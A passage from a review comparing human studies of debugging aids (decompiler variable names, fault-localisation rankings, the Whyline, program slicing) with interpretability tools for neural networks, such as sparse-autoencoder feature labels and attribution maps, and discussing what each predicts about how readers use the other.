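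DIRTY made no significant difference to accuracy or speed. Participants using it were an estimated 26 seconds slower per question and very slightly less accurate, but both estimates are uncertain. Judging by the standard error, the odds of a correct answer with DIRTY could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.6 to 1.45 times the odds without it, so a useful benefit and a serious harm are both still possible.

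Results on individual questions also differed from the average. On a function that joins two file paths, more participants answered correctly with DIRTY, perhaps because it correctly identified one of the inputs as text. On another function, participants with DIRTY took over three and a half minutes longer to reach the correct answer to one question. DIRTY had named a variable "ret", which programmers use for a value that a function returns, but this function never returned that variable. Yang and colleagues suspect that participants had to search the code for every return statement to confirm that the variable was never returned.

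DIRTY did the most obvious harm on a function called postorder, which goes through a tree-shaped data structure and runs a second function at each node. The researchers told participants what postorder's three arguments were for and asked them to match each argument to its purpose.

| Purpose of the argument | Plain decompiler output | With DIRTY's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| The tree | a1 | t, with type tree234 |
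| The function to run at each point | a2, with a function type | e, with no specific type |
| Extra information | a3 | cmp, with type cmpfn234 |

The suggestions look sensible, since "cmpfn" is a natural abbreviation of "comparison function". DIRTY had correctly worked out that one argument was a tree and another a function, but it had attached the function's name and type to the wrong argument. One line of code shows the mistake. In the plain version it is

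`v5 = a2(a3, a1);`

and in DIRTY's version it is

`ret = (e)(cmp, t);`

In the programming language C, f(x, y) means "run the function f on x and y", so the second argument must be the function in both versions, whatever its name.

Almost everyone who saw the plain version answered correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version did not (p = 0.011). Yang and colleagues also asked participants how they had reached their answers. Those who answered correctly had looked at what the code did with each argument. One wrote, "I ignored the types and looked at the use". Those who answered wrongly had mostly taken the names and types at face value. One called the naming "the main giveaway" and said the names were very descriptive.

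The misleading name may not be the only reason for these errors. The plain version declared a2 to be a function, but DIRTY replaced that declaration with a type that means only "some address in memory". Participants who saw DIRTY's version therefore lacked a correct clue in addition to seeing a misleading name. Separating the two effects would have required a third version with placeholder names and no informative types.

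Across all four functions, participants who answered wrongly rated DIRTY's types as more helpful than those who answered correctly (p = 0.025). This fits with too much trust leading to errors, but the correlation was only about 0.10. Participants also rated the types after answering, so some may have liked them because they seemed to confirm their answer. Participants strongly preferred DIRTY's names to the placeholders, though not its types.

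People who build tools that suggest variable names usually judge them by how closely the names match the originals. Yang and colleagues found that by most measures of similarity, participants took longer when the names were closer to the originals, and by some they also made more errors. The study doesn't show that accurate names are harmful, because it had only four functions, so each measure had at most four different values, and one difficult function could have produced the whole pattern. But the result is a reason to test names on readers instead of assuming that a high similarity score means they will help.

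### How researchers produce and score feature labels

One layer of a model can have hundreds of thousands of SAE features, far too many for people to label by hand. The standard automatic method comes from Bills and colleagues, who used it in 2023 to label 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. A program collects the examples that most activate a neuron or feature, and a language model describes what they have in common. EleutherAI, a research group that makes open-source labelling tools, has experimented with prompts that break the labelling into steps. The labelling model picks out a few interesting tokens, describes what the examples share, lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next, and then writes the label.

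A second language model usually tests the label by predicting activations from it. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in ten pieces of text, and scored the label by the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. EleutherAI's Delphi library has two simpler tests. In "detection", the model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it classifies whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

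A single score can conceal two different faults, which are easier to see with a pair of conditional probabilities. If a feature "fires" whenever its activation is above zero, then

precision = P(label applies | feature fires)

sensitivity = P(feature fires | label applies).

Low precision means the label is too narrow, because the feature also responds to things the label doesn't cover. If the feature doesn't respond to much of what the label covers, sensitivity is low and the label is too broad.

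As an invented example, take a feature with the label "contract" and a collection of 10,000 passages, 100 of which are contracts.

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other passages | 405 | 9,495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 495 | 9,505 | 10,000 |

The sensitivity is 90% (90/100), but the precision is only about 18% (90/495). Anyone who concludes from this feature firing that the model is reading a contract will be wrong more than four times out of five. The precision is low because the collection contains so many other passages, even though the feature fires on only 4% of them. If half the collection were contracts and these rates stayed the same, the precision would be about 96%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what text it was measured on.

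Whether precision or sensitivity matters more depends on the use. Someone reading an attribution graph relies on a label to interpret an active feature, so they need high precision. Someone who uses a "harmful request" feature to flag harmful requests needs high sensitivity, or they will miss some without knowing it.

A test made up of top-activating examples and a few random passages can miss both faults. Suppose the "contract" feature's five strongest examples are all contracts, and the tester adds five random passages. The chance that these include any of the 405 other passages on which the feature fires is

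1 − (1 − 0.0405)⁵ ≈ 19%.

About four times out of five, nothing in the test would reveal the low precision.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues made the matching argument about sensitivity in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They imagined a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label covers twice as much as it should, but a test of this kind will reveal the error only if one of the random passages happens to contain "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of including one, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score.

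### How accurate the labels are

Huang and colleagues tested real labels directly for both kinds of error. They took 300 of the GPT-2 XL labels with scores of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. For each label, a language model wrote sentences containing things the label covered, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired, and had the language model judge whether the label covered them. Sensitivity was 64% and precision was 50%. (Huang and colleagues call the first of these "precision" and the second "recall".) One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday.

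Among these high-scoring labels, those with higher scores were not more accurate. Some labels were also too vague to test properly. Over 30% of all the GPT-2 XL labels contained the phrase "related to", and it isn't clear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. These results are for 2023 labels of single neurons, which are often polysemantic, in an old model. SAEs and better language models should have made labels more accurate since then, but neither fixes the gaps in the scoring method.

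*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested SAE features in Gemma-2 2B without using their labels, to separate problems with a feature from problems with its label. A language model read 15 examples that activated a feature and wrote ten similar passages, and the researchers counted how many of the new passages activated it. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with high scores on a standard automatic test of interpretability, 82 activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

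The new passages could have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. So the features, rather than the passages, caused most of the failures. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" doesn't activate when a more specific one such as "algebra" does. A reader could predict this from the general feature's label only if the label listed the exceptions.

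Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 92–94% with 65,000 features to 85–87% with a million. These averages may be too high, since Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that didn't respond reliably to shortened examples. At the largest size, these exclusions removed 79% of the features.

Several groups have tried to improve labels by looking for evidence against them. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automatic labels are often too broad and overlook features with several meanings. They test a label on sentences that do not activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do. For the "contract" feature, a wedding vow would be a much harder test than a recipe. They also split labels into components and revise them repeatedly. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, have an AI agent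 propose several labels for each feature and design experiments to choose between them.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, apply this approach to features that researchers had identified with reasoning. Words such as "therefore" often accompany reasoning, so a feature that responds only to such words would have top-activating examples full of reasoning, and the label "reasoning" could easily pass a test that used only ordinary examples. Ma and colleagues insert tokens like these into other text to see whether the tokens alone make the feature fire, and use a language model to look for counterexamples.

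Better labels may not get better scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, judged Delphi's labels for 50 Gemma-2 features by hand and found fault with 19. Seven had the wrong scope, and seven missed that the feature was mainly about what the model would write next. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words to list tokens when 14 would have described the pattern.

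Parkhamchuk and Payne then had interpretability researchers write careful labels for 27 features, with the help of experiments on the model. In the detection test, the researchers' labels scored 58% and Delphi's scored 85%. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, while a researcher's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had trouble applying labels with qualifications. Parkhamchuk and Payne decided for themselves what made a label good, so the result doesn't prove that the researchers' labels were more accurate. But anyone who chooses labels by score may end up with simple ones that leave out a feature's less typical behaviour.

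Scores are also a poor guide to whether a feature is worth naming. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), trained SAEs scored 0.90 on an automatic interpretability test, while baselines with random components scored 0.87. The random directions suggested earlier as decoys for people would apparently often fool an automatic labeller too.

### Labels for what a feature does

Most labels describe when a feature fires. This is like naming a function after the situations in which a program calls it, without mentioning what the function does. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe labels based on when a feature fires as superficial. They instead insert a feature's direction into a language model's internal activity and train the model to describe the feature.

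Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work from the weights, without using any example text or asking a model for a description. An SAE feature has one direction that determines when it fires, r, and another that it adds to the model's activity when it does, w. Leaving out some details, they compute

input scores = r · E and output scores = w · U,

where E contains the model's representation of each input token and U converts its internal activity into a score for each possible next token. The first calculation gives the tokens that tend to turn the feature on, and the second gives the tokens that it makes more likely.

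In the two Gemma-2 models Liu and Deng studied, about a quarter of features had a coherent set of output tokens, such as "cold", "freezer" and "ice". That fraction depends on the thresholds they chose, and a feature can have a meaning without promoting a neat set of words. They checked the method by ablation. In 88 to 100% of pairs, removing a feature with coherent tokens changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature without them.

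Other features affected attention, which determines the earlier tokens the model draws on. Some concentrated a token's attention on a few targets, and others made a token attract attention from later ones. Removing these features changed attention much more than removing comparable features did. A person who read the label "legal documents" on such a feature would not learn that it helps determine which tokens the model attends to. The label could omit this role even if it had perfect precision and sensitivity.

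### What the naming studies predict for people who read labels

The decompiler study suggests that labels could be right most of the time and still not help on average. Suppose people answer 60% of questions about a feature correctly without a label, 75% with a good label and 35% with a bad one. If 38% of labels are bad, the proportion Parkhamchuk and Payne found fault with, people will answer just under 60% correctly overall, about the same as without labels. If users resemble Yang's participants, they will also like having the labels, and their ratings won't reliably show which ones are wrong.

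The postorder question suggests that the worst labels will be wrong but plausible. "Comparison function" reasonably described something in the code, but not the argument it was attached to. The labels of two features that often fire together might similarly be mixed up, and both would still seem to suit the passage.

Users of feature labels may find such mistakes harder to catch. Yang's more sceptical participants could settle the question by looking at the line that ran the function. A sceptical user of a feature page will probably look at the top-activating examples, but the label summarises those same examples, so they will nearly always fit it. The user would learn more by looking at weaker activations or switching the feature off, but can't do this for every feature in a graph with hundreds of labelled features.

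None of the labelling studies above compared people who had good labels, bad labels and no labels, so they don't test these predictions directly. Experiments with language models provide some related evidence. In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues found that a model's passages were less likely to activate a feature if the model had seen an automatic label as well as the examples. They attribute this to overly general labels. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, AI agents judged whether a change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Some agents had a tool for reading that model's activations, such as an SAE, but none of these agents did better than one that had only the transcript. Neither result shows how people would behave, and the second doesn't separate the effect of labels from the effect of the rest of the tool.

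A direct test could borrow the design of the decompiler study. Participants would see a feature's top-activating examples with its correct label, with the label of a similar feature, or with no label. They would then predict whether the feature fires on new passages, including near misses. Some participants could also see the examples before the label. If Avidan and Feitelson's developers did better because they read the code first, these participants should be harder to mislead with a wrong label.

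## Ranked suspects and attribution maps

A name or label helps only someone who is already looking at the right variable or feature. Most of a large program or network is irrelevant to the reader's question, so the reader first has to decide where to look. Programmers usually do this by searching for likely words. Researchers have also built tools that suggest where to look, including fault localisation for programs and attribution maps for neural networks.

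### How developers find relevant code

Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006) recorded the search in detail in *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*. Ten experienced Java programmers had 70 minutes to fix three bugs and add two features in a painting program they had never seen. The program had only about 500 lines of uncommented code in nine files. The researchers filmed the screens and logged 2,870 actions.

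In 40 of 48 attempts at a task, the developer began by searching for a word that seemed likely to appear in the relevant code. On average, 88% of a developer's searches led to nothing that was useful later, and developers spent about 36% of their time on irrelevant code. One bug left part of the canvas unpainted. Eight of the nine developers who worked on it searched for a method with "paint" in its name and found paintComponent, which was not the cause. For a bug in the colour controls, half the developers first opened a file called PencilPaint, but the file they needed was the more vaguely named PaintWindow.

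Ko and colleagues concluded that developers search for code that looks relevant, relate it to other code by following its connections, and collect the pieces they expect to need. When the connections stop looking promising, they go back to searching.

The same researchers revisited the study in 2025 in *A Retrospective on How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Information About Code*. They contrast it with an influential 1982 experiment in which Mark Weiser found that programmers remember "slices", the exact sets of statements that can affect a given variable. Weiser's participants read a page or two of printed code with meaningless names. The developers in the later study used a modern editor and gathered a looser "working set" of code that might matter. Its contents depended mostly on their early choices about what to look at, and the retrospective attributes much of the difference in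 success to these choices. That is plausible, but the evidence is recordings of ten people, and nobody controlled their first choices.

Information foraging theory tries to predict such choices by comparing a person who needs information to an animal hunting for food. *How Programmers Debug, Revisited* (Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues, 2013) applied it to debugging. The programmer is the predator, and the prey is whatever they need to know to fix the bug. Files and methods are patches where the prey may be. Words on the screen act as cues, and the "scent" of a cue is how likely the programmer thinks it is to lead to the prey. Scent concerns what the programmer will find by following a link, unlike a beacon, which suggests what the code in front of them does.

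Lawrance and colleagues had ten professional programmers think aloud while they worked on two bugs in a newsreader of about 80,000 lines. Remarks about scent outnumbered remarks about hypotheses by about four to one. The researchers also built a model that estimates scent from how closely the words near a link match the words in the bug report, and it predicted where programmers would go next more accurately than comparable models that ignored scent. The ratio may exaggerate the difference, because people can hold a hypothesis without mentioning it, and the researchers counted only explicit hypotheses about the bug or its fix. But the model's success suggests that much of a programmer's route depends on which words are visible.

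The nine professional developers in *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets* spent half their time on this kind of search, so a tool that pointed to the right place could save a lot of time.

### Ranking lines of code by suspicion

Fault localisation uses test results instead of words. If the tests that run a line tend to fail, and the tests that skip it tend to pass, the line is suspicious. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, score each line s by

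suspicion(s) = F(s) / (F(s) + P(s)),

where F(s) is the fraction of failing tests that run the line and P(s) is the fraction of passing tests that run it. A line that only failing tests run scores 1, and a line that only passing tests run scores 0.

Their example is a program that finds the middle one of three numbers. In Python, it would look like this:

```
 1  middle = c
 2  if b < c:
 3      if a < b:
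 4          middle = b
 5      elif a < c:
 6          middle = b      # should be a
 7  else:
 8      if a > b:
 9          middle = b
10      elif a > c:
11          middle = a
```

The program passes five of six tests. It fails on the numbers 2, 1 and 3, for which it returns 1 instead of 2.

| Line | Code | Passing tests that run it | Failing tests that run it | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
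| 6 | middle = b | 1 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 0.83 |
| 5 | elif a < c | 2 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | if a < b | 3 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 and 2 | middle = c; if b < c | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | middle = b | 1 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 0 |

Line 6 scores 1/(1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.83 and ranks first. One passing test also runs the line, with the numbers 3, 3 and 5, but gets the right answer because a and b are equal. Some simpler methods list only the lines that no passing test runs, so they would miss this fault.

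Jones and Harrold write that the programmer would find this fault at the first statement examined. But lines 4 and 9 are identical to line 6, and both are correct. To see that line 6 is wrong, the programmer has to work out, without help from the ranking, that b ≤ a < c whenever line 6 runs, so the middle number is a.

### Two experiments that disagree

In 2011 Parnin and Orso tested such a ranking on people in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* Their 34 participants were graduate students, some of whom had worked in industry for years. They had 30 minutes to fix a bug in Tetris that made square blocks rise when the player rotated them, and another 30 to fix a bug in NanoXML, a library that reads XML files. A plug-in ranked statements by Jones and Harrold's score and opened the code at any line the student clicked.

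In the main experiment, each of 24 students had the plug-in for one bug and only ordinary debugging tools for the other. The plug-in made no significant difference to the average time for either bug. Among the ten students who fixed both bugs, those with the plug-in took about 9 minutes on the Tetris bug, and those without it took over 14. But the researchers chose this group after seeing who had succeeded, so the result is less convincing than a planned comparison.

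The other ten students had the plug-in for both bugs. For half of them, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty Tetris line from 7th place down to 35th and the faulty NanoXML line from 83rd up to 16th.

| Bug | Original rank | Average time | Changed rank | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 7 | 10 min 12 s | 35 | 12 min 36 s |
| NanoXML | 83 | 15 min 12 s | 16 | 18 min 30 s |

Neither difference was significant, and the NanoXML times differed in the opposite direction from the one expected. With about five people in each group, only a very large effect would have reached significance. In the logs, students jumped around the list instead of reading it in order, often looking for a line that fitted a guess they had already made, which helps explain why rank mattered so little. Four of those with the demoted Tetris line started from the line now ranked third, which was in the same function.

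The logs also show that ten students in the main experiment clicked on the faulty line in the plug-in, but only one of them stopped using the plug-in at that point. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Some may have suspected the line and wanted to rule out others, but ten minutes is a long time for that in a half-hour task. In Tetris, the fault was a wrong setting for the number of positions a square block can take, and such a setting can be hard to tell from a correct one.

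The plug-in may have kept students from fixing the symptom instead of the cause, a benefit that the times don't measure. Quite a few students without it left the wrong Tetris setting alone and changed the rotation code so that the symptom disappeared, but none of the students with the plug-in did this.

Xia, Bao and colleagues got a much more favourable result in 2016, in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*. They asked 36 professional developers to try to fix four bugs each, drawn from 16 real bugs in four open-source projects totalling 257,000 lines of code. One group of 12 had an "accurate" tool that always ranked the fault in the top five of ten suspects, another had a "mediocre" tool that always ranked it between sixth and tenth, and the last had no such tool.

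| Group | Bugs fixed | Average time per fixed bug |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool | 98% | 11 minutes |
| Mediocre tool | 94% | 16 minutes |
| No tool | 77% | 26 minutes |

All the differences in time were significant. They may understate the benefit, because the averages exclude bugs that developers failed to fix, and the group without a tool failed most often.

Xia and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the ranks that each experiment compared. Most developers in their study checked the first five suspects in order, but only a third continued in order to the sixth. Moving a fault from 83rd to 16th would therefore make little difference, since few people would reach either position. Their study also had more participants and bugs, so it could detect smaller effects.

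The experiment's design probably helped too. Xia and colleagues simulated their tools by shuffling the lines that the tests ran and moving the faulty ones up the list, so the fault was always among the ten suspects shown. No real tool is that reliable, and several of Parnin and Orso's students gave up on the NanoXML list because it contained too many false leads. The developers also had no description of the bug, only tests that passed or failed, so those without a tool had little idea where to begin. The NanoXML error message, by contrast, listed the methods that were running at the time.

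In a third experiment, with more participants, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2016) tested 207 people on 17 tasks and found that a ranking tended not to make debugging more efficient (*Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis*). According to Xia and colleagues, the participants were students and the programs had between 17 and 500 lines. In programs that short, a tool can't save much searching, however many people take part.

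One of the bugs in the study by Xia and colleagues shows how a ranking can help. A line in a statistics function divided a whole number by two and lost the remainder. None of the three developers without a tool fixed it. One of them had guessed that some operation was losing precision, but there were too many mathematical operations to tell which. All three developers with the accurate tool fixed the bug, in 7 to 16 minutes. One of them paused the program at the suspicious line, saw a whole number where there should have been a fraction, and understood the problem immediately. Programmers know this kind of mistake well, so they needed little more than its location to fix it.

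### How a gradient map is computed

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score, much as fault localisation gives each line of code one. Suppose f(x) is the score that an image classifier gives to "wolf" for an image x. The simplest gradient map assigns to pixel i the value

mᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|,

which is how steeply the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.05, its value is about 5. The computer first runs the network forwards to get the score, then works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. One backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel.

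An attribution map of derivatives shows how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input, which can differ from how much the inputs contribute. For example, a toy network with inputs a and b outputs min(a + b, 1). When both inputs are 1, their sum is 2, so slightly changing either one leaves the output at 1. Both derivatives are zero and the map is blank, even though setting both inputs to zero would reduce the output to zero.

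Integrated gradients, a common refinement, avoids this problem by starting from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and adding up the derivatives on the way to the real image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

With a baseline of zero, each derivative in the toy network is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each input therefore gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output of 1.

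Neither formula contains anything like a failed test. A suspicion score at least relates to an error, whereas a map marks whatever influences the output, right or wrong. Pixels can't be faulty the way a line of code can, so the viewer has to judge whether the network should be using the part of the image the map highlights.

### Early studies of attribution maps

People can make this judgement well when the problem is obvious. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The students then saw maps made by hiding parts of each image and recording how the score changed, after which only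 three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. There was no control group, so a second look may account for some of the change, but probably not for most of it.

A map can also look convincing when it has little to do with what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so its maps should change. Plain gradient maps did change. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass and produces sharper pictures, gave maps that hardly changed when the higher layers became random. It failed similarly on networks trained with shuffled labels. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector. They outlined the object in the picture, which is what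 a viewer would expect a good explanation to highlight.

Passing these checks shows only that a map depends on the network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether maps help people catch faulty networks. They gave dog-breed classifiers known defects. Some had learned from wrong labels, some relied on the background, and some had random weights in their last layer. The 54 participants, acting as quality testers, saw images, a classifier's predictions and attribution maps, and had to decide whether the classifier was fit to sell. Participants relied mostly on whether the predictions were correct, and they failed to identify defective classifiers from the maps. Since the predictions offered an easier clue, the experiment doesn't show how people would have done with maps alone. A tester who sees only correct predictions would have to rely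 on the maps, and a hidden defect is most dangerous in that situation.

The researchers also compared the maps themselves. The maps could show that a classifier relied on the background, since the background is a region that a map can highlight. They could not conclusively identify training images with wrong labels, because a label is not part of the image.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied defects that the user doesn't know to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to rely on artefacts they had added to images, such as a small tag or a blurred background. Someone who suspects the tag can give the network tagged images and check whether the map highlights the tag. Someone who doesn't suspect it will probably look at ordinary images, so the researchers compared the maps of defective and normal networks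 for those images. The maps were ineffective at revealing an unknown artefact, especially the blur, which has no distinct shape. Maps could also highlight an artefact that a normal network did not rely on, which could lead a user to try to fix a problem that didn't exist.

The largest of these experiments, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022), had nearly 1,000 participants and tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, a gradient method that highlights broad regions of an image. The researchers hid the names of the classes so participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They found about 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four possible predictions, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one.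 They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Attribution maps in 2026

These experiments used image classifiers that are now old, so their percentages may not apply to current models or to maps of text. More recent evidence suggests that the way people use the maps does not yet reflect the earlier findings. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Feature attribution and saliency maps were the subject of 18% of the papers, and concept-based explanations such as SAEs were the subject of 31%. Only 11% of the papers included a user study.

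Attribution is much more prominent in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, covering 16 techniques in total. Across all explanation methods, 18 respondents had chosen theirs partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten partly because it had rigorous research behind it. Eight had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or assumed they were. Fifteen said not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge.

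Even so, 26 of the 34 found the explanations at least moderately helpful. This may be partly because people with good experiences were more willing to answer, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. The maps may also help with some tasks, such as spotting snow behind a wolf. But respondents who had never checked a map's faithfulness would have struggled to tell a helpful map from one that only looked reasonable, so we can't tell from the ratings how often the maps helped.

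### What the user has to recognise

To find a fault, a person has to look at it and then recognise it:

P(find) = P(look) × P(recognise | look).

A ranked list of suspects or an attribution map mainly increases the chance that a user looks at the fault. Suppose it doubles that chance from 40% to 80%. If users recognise the fault 90% of the time when they see it, their chance of identifying it rises from 36% to 72%. If they recognise it only 10% of the time, that chance rises from 4% to 8%, and most users look at the fault without recognising it.

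This explanation fits the results for both programs and networks. Lost remainders and snowy backgrounds are easy to recognise, and pointing to them helped a great deal. The Tetris setting, the wrong assignment in the middle-number program and the blurred background are much harder to recognise. It still needs a proper test, because none of these experiments varied how recognisable the fault was while keeping the tool the same.

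Programmers can often make a fault easier to recognise by checking the values of variables while the program runs. Nearly all the tool users in the study by Xia and colleagues paused the program at the suspicious lines to do this. The lost remainder was obvious from the value, though it might not have been from the code. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Enlightened Debugging*, built this step into a tool called Enlighten. It picks a suspicious method call, shows the developer the inputs and output, and has the developer judge whether the result is correct, then uses the answer to choose the next question. A developer can often tell that 1 is not the middle value of 2, 1 and 3 without knowing which line is wrong. In a study with 24 participants and four faults, people who used Enlighten found more faults and found them faster.

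Some newer tools also explain the fault in words. *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents clear descriptions of the fault as an advantage, particularly for beginners, of using language models for fault localisation. A correct description could help people recognise a fault they would otherwise overlook.

Users of attribution maps can sometimes do something similar by editing the input. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can replace the snow with grass and see whether "wolf" becomes "husky". A changed answer is much easier to interpret than a coloured patch. But the user has to think of the snow first, and may never think to test other cues, such as a blurred background.

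Maps of text make recognition harder still, because the words a map highlights are often the right ones. A map of the Dallas prompt that highlights "Dallas" and "capital" would look the same whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had only learned to associate Dallas with Austin. Someone worried about the second possibility could not recognise it from the map.

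## Following cause and effect through a circuit diagram

An attribution graph includes the steps between the words of a prompt and the model's answer, which an attribution map leaves out. To read the graph, a person starts from the output and traces its causes backwards, as programmers often do when they debug.

### How programmers trace dependencies

A program that prints a wrong total may contain hundreds of lines that have nothing to do with the total. A slice for the total contains only the lines that can affect it. Weiser (1981), in *Program Slicing*, gives an example that would look something like this in Python:

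```
1  x, y = read_two()
2  total = 0
3  other = 0
4  if x <= 1:
5      other = y
6  else:
7      z = read_one()
8      total = x * y
9  print(total, other)
```

The slice for "total" at line 9 consists of lines 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Line 8 depends on line 1 for data because it multiplies x by y, and on line 4 for control because the test on x determines whether line 8 runs. Weiser's algorithm works backwards from the chosen variable and collects the lines that pass data to it. It then adds the tests that control those lines and the lines that pass data to those tests, repeating these steps until it finds no new lines. The slice includes every line that makes a difference to the variable, though it may also include some that don't.

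Weiser also tested whether programmers put slices together in their heads. Twenty-one experienced programmers debugged three programs of 75 to 150 lines. They then saw code fragments with the variables renamed and rated how likely each was to have been in one of the programs. They recognised the slice that led to the bug in almost half of all cases, which was not significantly worse than they recognised adjacent lines and much better than they recognised a slice unrelated to the bug. They may simply have read the relevant lines more often, but even that would mean they had followed dependencies and not just the order of the lines on the page.

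Weiser's first slicing tool reduced a 380-line program to slices of about 100 lines on average. It was almost useless on a 15-line routine for multiplying matrices, because nearly every statement affected the product. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, and almost every number in a network affects the output, so a true slice would be close to the whole network. Attribution graphs keep only the strongest influences, so they are smaller, but unlike a slice, they can leave out something relevant.

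Programmers also have to decide how much of a program to trace. In 1987 Littman and colleagues watched experienced programmers modify a program of about 250 lines. Those who traced the whole program systematically made the change correctly, while those who read only what they thought they needed missed interactions between distant parts and failed. Yet when Koenemann and Robertson (1991) observed experts modifying a complex Pascal program, the experts read only the parts they considered relevant. They built up their understanding from individual statements only where the code was directly relevant or they had no hypothesis that worked. Systematic reading is safer, but it soon becomes impossible as programs grow. The user of an attribution graph cannot choose to trace the whole network, because the software has removed most of it before they start.

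Sillito and colleagues recorded what programmers wanted to know while they changed unfamiliar code, and sorted their questions into 44 types. Programmers used some questions to find a starting point and others, such as "What calls this method?", to move from there to neighbouring code. Harder questions were about how a connected set of pieces works together, or how several such sets relate to each other. The programming tools of the time helped much less with these.

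Many hard questions concern every path a program could take, not just one run. In 2010, LaToza and Myers called these "reachability questions". A developer might ask what could still change a value after the user clicks "Save". When LaToza and Myers observed 17 developers at work, nine of the ten longest activities involved a reachability question.

### Asking why a program did something

The Whyline is a debugging tool that does much of this tracing for the programmer. It records a run of a Java program and can display the output as it looked at any moment. The user clicks on something in the output, picks a question about it from a menu, and gets the chain of events that caused it, along with the code for each event. In the painting program that Ko and colleagues used in their 2006 study, someone whose line comes out in the wrong colour can ask why it has that colour. The answer leads to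 the statement that created the colour, which wrongly takes its blue value from the green slider. Developers without the Whyline took a median of 10 minutes to find this bug, mostly by searching the code for "color".

The user can also ask why something didn't happen. The Whyline then displays the code that would have produced the missing output and the test that stopped that code from running.

*Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) reports an experiment with 20 master's students who had a median of 1.5 years' experience in industry. They had up to 30 minutes to find the cause of each of two real bugs in a 150,000-line program. Half used the Whyline, and half used a conventional debugger with an otherwise identical interface. All ten Whyline users found the cause of the first bug, compared with three of the other ten, and they took about half as long.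 Four Whyline users found the cause of the second bug, and nobody in the other group did. Neither group could edit the program, which developers often do to test an idea, so the Whyline's advantage may be smaller in ordinary work.

Whyline users rarely searched the code for words, while the other group typically searched seven or eight times per bug. People in the other group often read a method, decided it was unimportant and never returned to it, even when it contained the bug. Whyline users took less time to decide they had found the faulty method, and they were usually right.

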